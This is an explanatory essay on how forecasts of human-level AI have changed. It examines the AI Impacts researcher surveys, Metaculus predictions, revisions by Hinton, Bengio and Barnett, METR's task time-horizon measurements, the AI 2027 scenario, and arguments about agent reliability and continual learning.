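They first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its curve starts at zero, rises, and levels off at 100%, with one number setting the shape and another the scale. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass exactly through three points, so the fit is approximate. And because the curve must eventually reach 100%, it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive.

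The analysts then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist within t years, and there are N people, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. In 2023, 1,714 curves went into the average for HLMI.

This date can differ a lot from the typical respondent's answer. If three researchers have medians of 10, 20 and 300 years, and each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, their probabilities after 20 years are 75%, 50% and about 5%, which average 43%. The average takes more than 26 years to reach 50%, over six years longer than the middle researcher's median, because one forecast is very long.

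Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in December 2024, in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He tried using the middle probability for each year, which gives exactly 20 years in the example above, instead of the average. This changed the results on the real data a lot, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The middle value better describes a typical researcher, while the average takes more account of minorities, which may be what a government wants if it can't tell which minority is right. Replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves made almost no difference, so the objections to its shape don't matter much in practice.

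Adamczewski was most confident about changing the presentation to show the range of individual answers alongside the combined date. Some respondents expected HLMI within a few years and others not for centuries, and many seem not to have known how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

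### How much depends on the wording

Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance of HLMI arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should produce the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first produced the 17-year wait mentioned earlier and the second the 34-year wait.

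The two versions had also produced different answers the year before, when Grace (2022) reported waits of 29 and 46 years. The gap was 17 years in both surveys, and both waits fell by 12 years from the first survey to the second. The small change in wording therefore affected the forecasts more than developments in AI between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 did.

This makes 2047 hard to rely on. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and gave the two equal weight. The surveys are better evidence that opinion changed, because the wording affected the date but hardly affected the size of the shift. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, at 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

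The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is much larger. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest two more explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

The survey's instruction to ignore adoption is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues had time to study the survey, but they still describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

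In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the two dates don't make sense together. He argued that "every task" is already a very high bar, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people.

When respondents suggested which occupation would be automated last, their answers most often fell under computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers evidently thought that work like their own would be automated last. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing every task by 2047. The two figures come from different calculations, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

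Adamczewski responded by pooling the answers to the two questions, because he thought they described almost the same event. He had moderate confidence in this. The pooled date must fall between 2047 and 2116, depending partly on how much weight each question gets. Few respondents, if any, had to face the problem themselves, because AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of participants.

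### The Metaculus forecast

The surveys were taken a year or more apart, whereas forecasters on Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time. Its main question about general AI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the expected wait for general AI fell from 50 years to five between 2020 and 2024. It has since lengthened a little. In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than those they gave a year earlier.

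For the question to resolve, a single AI system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges who are trying to catch it out can use text, images and sound.
- It assembles a complicated model car from the instructions, using a robot body.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

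80,000 Hours calls this definition too strict because of the model car. It also calls it too loose, because nothing on the list requires a system to work independently on a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. Either ability would do more to transform the economy or speed up research than passing the Turing test would.

Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI. It replaces the robot task with an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and requires a good score on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam. People sometimes quote its date as a forecast of AGI, though most definitions of AGI require much more. In the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, the forecast date moved roughly a decade earlier after Google and DeepMind published papers on several new models.

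Other forecasters have used the main Metaculus definition, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030, considerably earlier than its forecast from the year before. Both groups had good forecasting records, but they gave similar probabilities for dates 18 years apart. The superforecasters had answered before ChatGPT and knew less about AI, while Samotsvety's members had chosen to spend their time on AI, and people who do that probably tend to think it is important.

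The crowd repeatedly moved its date earlier as its forecast fell from 50 years to five, so its earlier revisions were probably too small. Forecasters who have taken proper account of the evidence should be about as likely to move their date later as earlier. The later forecast wasn't necessarily right either, and the two-year reversal suggests that by early 2025 the crowd may have gone slightly too far.

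### Hinton, Bengio and Barnett

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. Two days after the interview appeared, he predicted on Twitter that it would take 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

Hinton's reason was how well the new systems learned. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 had learned far more facts than any one person knows. He had spent decades trying to make artificial networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain's way of learning was better. He now suspected that the artificial way was better. Thousands of copies of a network could also each be trained on different material and share what they had learned,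 which people can do only slowly, by talking.

Andrew Ng had made a similar comparison in 2015 and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that translation programs needed far more text than a person could ever read, while Hinton found that language models stored far more knowledge per connection than the brain does. Both can be true, since a network can use its connections well and still need a great deal of data. That need is a problem only if the data run out, and in 2023 the internet still had a lot of unused text.

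Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, revised his forecast even more. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Systems such as ChatGPT had mastered language sooner than he expected. He thought they still lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning that people use on unfamiliar problems, but he had been working on that himself and no longer saw why it should take decades.

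Bengio was unusually open about how feelings had influenced his earlier forecast. He wrote that he had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years but had not taken them to heart, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. That is a reason to trust the earlier forecast less, but fear may also have affected his judgment when he made the new one.

The two men had worked in the same field for decades and had known each other for most of that time, so their agreement on a new forecast is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. LeCun, the third winner of the award, was not persuaded by the same systems. He argued that language models lacked a grasp of the physical world and could not plan, and that human-level AI would need different methods.

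Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil, is in some ways a more useful case because he had already published his reasons for a long forecast. His 2021 post *Three reasons to expect long AI timelines* argued that new technology spreads slowly, that people overestimate how general AI systems are, and that regulation would slow things down. In 2022 he and a colleague offered to bet against people with short timelines. The two would lose if AI reached specific milestones by 2026.

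By December 2022 Barnett had changed his mind. In *Updating my AI timelines* he explained that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which a single mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using the models, including ChatGPT, convinced him that this barrier was much weaker than he had thought. In March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, he conceded the bet nearly three years early. He had not yet lost, but he expected to, and thought any win would be only on a technicality.

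A chatbot's performance could refute only one of Barnett's three reasons, the one about generality. ChatGPT provided very little evidence about how quickly factories would reorganise or what governments would ban. A forecaster whose long timeline rested mainly on those two reasons could have seen the same progress and kept roughly the same date, especially if the forecast was about economic effects.

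### Evidence or mood

Grace has said that ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the shift in the 2023 survey, and that the size of its effect on researchers was unexpected. ChatGPT should not have greatly surprised them, because OpenAI built it from a model much like ones already available to developers, and anyone who followed the field closely could have used something similar months before. This seems to support the view that the shift reflected a change in mood. But the survey went to researchers across AI, including many in vision and robotics, and for some of them ChatGPT may have been their first serious look at a language model.

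Some of the other answers also suggest that a general feeling influenced the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked whether progress in the respondent's own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. In 2022, 56% said it had, and in 2023, 60%, which suggests that researchers had not noticed much of a change in their own work. Yet the expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labour from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, as though respondents had shortened their forecasts by the same proportion whatever the milestone.

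Forecast dates for particular tasks moved much less than the date for HLMI. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. On average, the dates moved only one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. But most of these tasks were expected within a decade or so, which left less room for a large shift. If respondents in 2022 expected a task in 2030 and respondents in 2023 expected it in 2029, the wait fell from eight years to six, a cut of a quarter. That is a smaller proportional cut than the one for HLMI, but the difference is much smaller than the comparison of one year with 13 suggests.

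Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare. Part of this shift was automatic. If researchers in 2016 expected something within five years, and researchers in 2023 thought it still hadn't happened, the new date had to be later. Even so, the shift shows that the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic about a number of tasks, although people now remember their survey mainly for being too pessimistic.

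Forecasts for individual jobs also moved in different directions. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected machines to take longer to replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but less time to replace AI researchers. These changes reflect what had happened since 2016, as self-driving vehicles and robots disappointed people while programs that handled text and code improved quickly. A wave of enthusiasm would presumably have brought all four dates forward. AI Impacts reports that from 2022 to 2023 the date for automating AI researchers came forward by 25 years, and the date for AI writing a bestselling novel, which researchers had put at 2049 in 2016, moved to about 2030.

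Evidence from before ChatGPT also suggested that forecasters were underestimating the speed of AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers Karnofsky had relied on, commissioned professional forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests. On difficult problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022. Google's Minerva scored 50%, which they had not expected until about 2025. Google released Minerva on June 30, when AI Impacts was already collecting answers for its 2022 survey.

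Language models then reached several of the surveys' milestones earlier than researchers had forecast. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but students were using ChatGPT to do their homework by the end of 2022. The forecast for simple Python code was even less accurate, considering how recent it was. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write such code by around 2027. In October 2023 they brought the date forward to 2025, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI could certainly do it by 2024, and perhaps already could when the researchers answered.

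## Early 2025: forecasts of two to five years

In the autumn of 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI might arrive in as little as ten years. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also sounded more confident that month. During the spring, people outside those companies published measurements and arguments that made such dates seem plausible.

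### Three company leaders and their milestones

The statements that 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* collects from the three leaders describe different things, so they do not make up a single forecast. Hassabis used AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Sam Altman wrote in January that "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", which is a claim about the method and gives no date. Dario Amodei, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016 and now ran Anthropic, said he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" would arrive within two or three years.

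Amodei described this milestone more fully in February, after an AI summit in Paris. He said AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Altman gave a looser schedule later in the year, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that agents that do "real cognitive work" had already arrived in 2025. Systems that could work out new insights would probably follow in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might appear in 2027.

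Only Amodei gave anything like a range of probabilities. Hassabis's "three to five years" could be a median or just the most likely period.

The leaders spoke a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The company said o3 could solve 25% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models could solve almost none.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

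Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published his own argument in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He thought the company leaders were too optimistic, but that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% was clearly overconfident. He listed what had been driving progress and asked how long each driver could continue.

The oldest driver was larger training runs. Todd estimated that effective computation was growing about twelvefold a year and that GPT-4 had used about 300,000 times as much as GPT-2. At that rate, another increase of the same size would take about five years, from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2028. He expected a training run of that size to cost around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

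The newest driver was the training behind o3. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust the model to make successful reasoning more likely. In 2023, GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a test of doctoral-level science questions. In late 2024, o1, the model before o3, scored 70%, about as well as experts in each field. The Chinese company DeepSeek had got similar results with only about $1 million of computation for this stage of training, so developers had room to spend much more.

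Models that reason more reliably can also think usefully for longer. Todd estimated that the length of useful thinking had grown from about a minute to the equivalent of an hour. Reliability also matters for agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A seemingly small improvement can therefore take an agent from nearly useless to fairly useful.

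Todd expected these drivers to last until about 2028 and perhaps 2032. After that, electricity, chip factories and the supply of researchers would become harder to expand. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and repeating that growth would require 30,000 by about 2029. If AI had not begun to do much of the research by then, progress would probably slow.

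Like the limit on spending, these bottlenecks make AGI more likely before 2030 than in a similar period afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence of whether progress by 2030 will be enough for AGI. Todd admitted that AI might master well-defined tasks and still do badly at long, vague projects that require a lot of background knowledge. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises only by a factor of about 1.8.

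### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published the measurement that most influenced the debate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the best models beat experts on exam-style questions but could not reliably do the job of a remote assistant. The researchers suspected that the models mostly had the necessary knowledge but had trouble stringing many actions together. They therefore measured models by the length of the tasks they could complete, defining length as the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

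*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, revised version) describes 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

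To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. According to a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

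Task lengths are based only on successful attempts, and 272 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed. A task that most people fail can therefore count as short. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, the host Daniel Filan gave an extreme example. If one person in 10,000 can do something in an hour and everyone else fails, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time then has a horizon below one hour, although it does far better than most people.

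Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the formula gives one half. In March 2025, the models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

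GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, and the revision added o3 at 110 minutes. The increase from two seconds to 50 minutes is about ten and a half doublings in six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the leading models and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

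They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will look much the same.

Progress also seemed to have sped up. The doubling time for models from 2024 onwards appeared to be between four and five months, and o3 was well above the long-run trend line. But only seven leading models had come out in that period, so Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend.

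### From one hour to a working month

The researchers extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A new employee often starts to be useful after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might be able to learn its way around a company as a person does. If D is the doubling time in months, the wait is

D × log₂(target length / present length)

Going from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. That would take 52 months, until mid-2029, if each doubling takes seven months, and just under 30 months, until autumn 2027, if each takes four. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year, so the table also includes a doubling time of twelve months.

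| Target, at 50% success | Doublings | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 3.0 | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | Late 2026 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 | Early 2036 |

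Errors in the estimate of the present horizon have a limited effect on the forecast. If METR had overestimated it by a factor of ten, reaching any given horizon would take 3.3 more doublings, or just under two years at the seven-month rate. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they apply to every doubling. If the doubling time is twelve months instead of four, the eight-hour horizon arrives two years later and the 2,000-hour horizon more than seven years later.

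The choice of target matters about as much. Two people who accept the same graph can disagree by more than three years if one thinks a week-long horizon is enough to transform software work and the other insists on a year-long one. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for the month-long horizon, but it assumes that the trend continues and that METR's tasks resemble real work. They said most of their uncertainty came from those two assumptions. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading models had passed a 16-hour horizon by September 2026, which is closer to the four-month trend.

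### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, gives a much more detailed forecast. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. The scenario measures this speedup by comparing the company's progress on algorithms with what its staff would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress on algorithms |
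|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Nearly as good as the best research engineers, with weaker judgement about what to study | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
| Mid-2027 | Does most of the research | 10 times |

After this, OpenBrain builds a superhuman AI researcher, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence.

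A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time and somebody has to choose which ones to run. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computation. If the supply of computation grows as before, overall AI progress is therefore about 2.5 times as fast.

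Eli Lifland told AXRP that, under the forecast, coding might become fully automated in 2026 or early 2027, and AGI might follow within months or a year.

The first step requires faster progress than METR's faster trend. *AI 2027* suggests that by March 2027, AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. Models' 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, so a model with a one-hour 50% horizon in March 2025 could do 12-minute tasks with 80% success. If its 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 13 hours after two years. Reaching two working years in the same period would take more than 14 doublings.

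This can happen only if the doublings get faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, fourteen doublings take about 24 months, and the horizon becomes infinite less than three months later. If each doubling takes only 10% less time, the horizon reaches two years in October 2027. There are too few recent data points to tell whether the figure is 10% or 15%.

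Lifland expected acceleration mostly for conceptual reasons. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen under steady exponential growth. He also thought that moving from hundred-year projects to five-hundred-year ones takes fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. Both points may be right, but neither shows when the acceleration will start. His original model gave 45% to accelerating growth, 45% to steady exponential growth and 10% to something slower. Lifland called the shape of this curve one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with wide disagreement about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

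The second step relies on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Lifland said his team's estimates made a very fast takeoff plausible, though with a lot of uncertainty. He also thought the two steps were linked, because if full coding automation arrives early, it must have needed relatively little computation and algorithmic progress, and the later stages will probably need less as well.

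A survey from August 2025 gives some idea of how other forecasters saw this step. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was before 2029, with six years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace fitting into two. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The groups were tiny, but most respondents thought this acceleration unlikely, even though it is far less than *AI 2027* describes.

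The year in the title was also earlier than the authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing in 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's was around 2031. All of them still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, because their forecasts had long tails. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. AI 2027 stated that AI progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, but many readers took the title as a prediction. In November 2025, after lengthening their forecasts, the authors added a note to prevent this.

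### Real work, reliability and commercial interest

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, nothing changes while the AI works, and there are no colleagues to consult. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes or resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau.

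That is a decent reply if real work is harder by some fixed factor, which would delay the dates by a year or two, but it is weaker if models are improving more slowly on real work. Developers can train models directly on anything they can score, so skills that are hard to score may well improve more slowly, and even METR's messiest tasks had automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled out slower progress on the tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

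They also tested models on problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. So an AI with a one-hour horizon may only manage what an experienced insider does in 3 to 12 minutes. This matters less for the forecast if AI can learn the background insiders have, and that possibility was part of the reason for choosing a month as the target.

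A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calculated that AI would reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%. If horizons double every seven months, this makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth as long. If the ratio is one-fifth, AI would reach a month-long horizon at 80% success in late 2030 if horizons double every seven months, or in mid-2028 if they double every four.

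Some jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's formula implies that the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach 99% on a given task more than four years after it reached 50%. This is only a rough guide, because Kwa and colleagues warned that they had too few tasks to measure success rates that high. The delay matters less when results are easy to check. If a test reliably detects failures and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time. Retrying in this way works for a lot of code, but not for a negotiation or a surgical operation.

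Critics also pointed to the company leaders' commercial interest in early dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected readers to dismiss the leaders' forecasts as "just hype". They replied, "We have no desire to hype AI ourselves", but still thought superintelligence by the end of the decade was strikingly plausible. A commercial interest doesn't prove the dates wrong, and anyone who ignored the leaders could still use METR's published data to estimate that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks in mid-2029.

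Not all forecasters without a company to promote agreed with the company leaders. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, compared Metaculus's forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2031 with AI researchers' forecast of an even chance by 2047. The leaders' dates were a little earlier than those of the most engaged amateurs, on Metaculus, and far earlier than those of the wider field.

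Critics had a more specific complaint about Amodei's earlier forecasts. In August 2023 he had said that a system that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Eighteen months later he was again talking about two or three years. Todd replied that Amodei had not simply postponed the same prediction, because doing new scientific research is much harder than holding a conversation like an educated person.

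## The reasons given for forecasts of about ten years

In 2025, a number of researchers put AGI five to twenty years away, while the heads of the leading AI companies, whose models these researchers knew well, named dates before 2030. Most of the researchers expected AGI to arrive eventually and to matter a great deal. They argued that AI agents were too unreliable, that models lacked abilities every employee has, that language models were the wrong foundation, or that limited computing power and data would slow progress. Some also relied on their general sense of how long hard problems take to solve.

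### Reliability

Andrej Karpathy forecast that it would take ten years to build an agent that a company would choose over a human employee or intern. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about this in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said that many of his intuitions came from the five years he spent leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars.

A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. Eleven years later, he still considered self-driving unfinished because there were few cars, they lost money, and he suspected that remote staff helped them more than passengers realised.

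Karpathy called the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. Tesla added two or three nines in the five years he worked there.

Reliability at each step matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of N steps with probability p^N. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

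| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost never | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In this simple model, each extra nine of reliability lets an agent do tasks ten times as long with about the same success rate, so gaining nines at a steady rate is equivalent to METR's steady doubling of time horizons. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling and 13 months at four. Tesla's pace works out to 20 to 30 months per nine. Going from one nine to five would take seven to ten years at Tesla's pace, but less than four and a half at METR's faster rate. The march of nines therefore takes about a decade only if agents need about five nines and gain them as slowly as cars did.

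Karpathy argued that mistakes in important software can be as serious as mistakes on the road, since a single one can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel replied that people usually blame the slow progress of self-driving on the harm a failure can cause. A human driver makes a mistake only about once every seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He also objected that much of the decade had gone into teaching cars to see and to cope with unfamiliar situations, which newer models can already do to some extent. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this newer models could do without extra work. He agreed with Patel about cost, since running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car.

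The arithmetic also treats failures as random, but METR's data suggest that many are not. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Some failures must therefore come from particular things the model can't do, which running it again won't fix. This fits Karpathy's description of self-driving, where engineers kept finding new "pockets of behavior that need patching".

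Nobody has a good measurement of how many nines of reliability current agents have. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found to be almost identical. The length of the 99% horizon is much less certain than its trend. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier suggestion that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. He noted that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but one makes the 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other does.

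Even the claim in Ord's title may be too strong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of this kind can't show whether the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same first steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time, largely because the longer tasks came with longer lists to read. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short task may therefore get fewer right in a long one, in which case 37% is too optimistic.

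The strongest support from 2026 for Karpathy's view is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. But their reliability score differs from Karpathy's nines, which are success rates. They score consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time both score 0.64, so this part of the score can stay flat while an agent becomes far more useful.

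### Learning on the job

Patel had made the case for a later date that June, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, so models should be good at them, but he rated the results five out of ten. The larger problem was that the models didn't improve with practice. Patel's human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what worked, whereas a model started from the same place every time.

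He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

Models do learn during a session. Patel found that if he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained what was wrong with it, the model's next suggestion was often good, but the model had lost this understanding by the next session. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel said that one version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and stores about 0.07 bits per token in its permanent parameters. During a session, its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what the parameters store to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

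Patel thought that without continual learning, the AI of mid-2025 would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs even if companies made full use of it. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He saw no obvious way to build continual learning into current models, but the seven years to 2032 seemed long enough for somebody to find one, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

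An *AI 2027* co-author replied below the essay that his forecasts and the essay's were closer than they looked. He roughly accepted 2028 as the date for AI that could do the taxes, but thought such AI would soon speed up research, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would come later in 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether continual learning was a separate ability. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that AI can do this too, though it judges its own work less reliably and needs more examples. He said both weaknesses are shrinking, and developers could also compensate by giving AI far more practice than any employee gets.

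Other researchers thought something new was needed. Demis Hassabis forecast three to five years in January 2025 but five to ten by September, when he said one or two breakthroughs were probably still missing. He also mentioned continual learning. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November that AI able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", because researchers did not understand how people generalise so reliably from what they have learned. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expected scaling to keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

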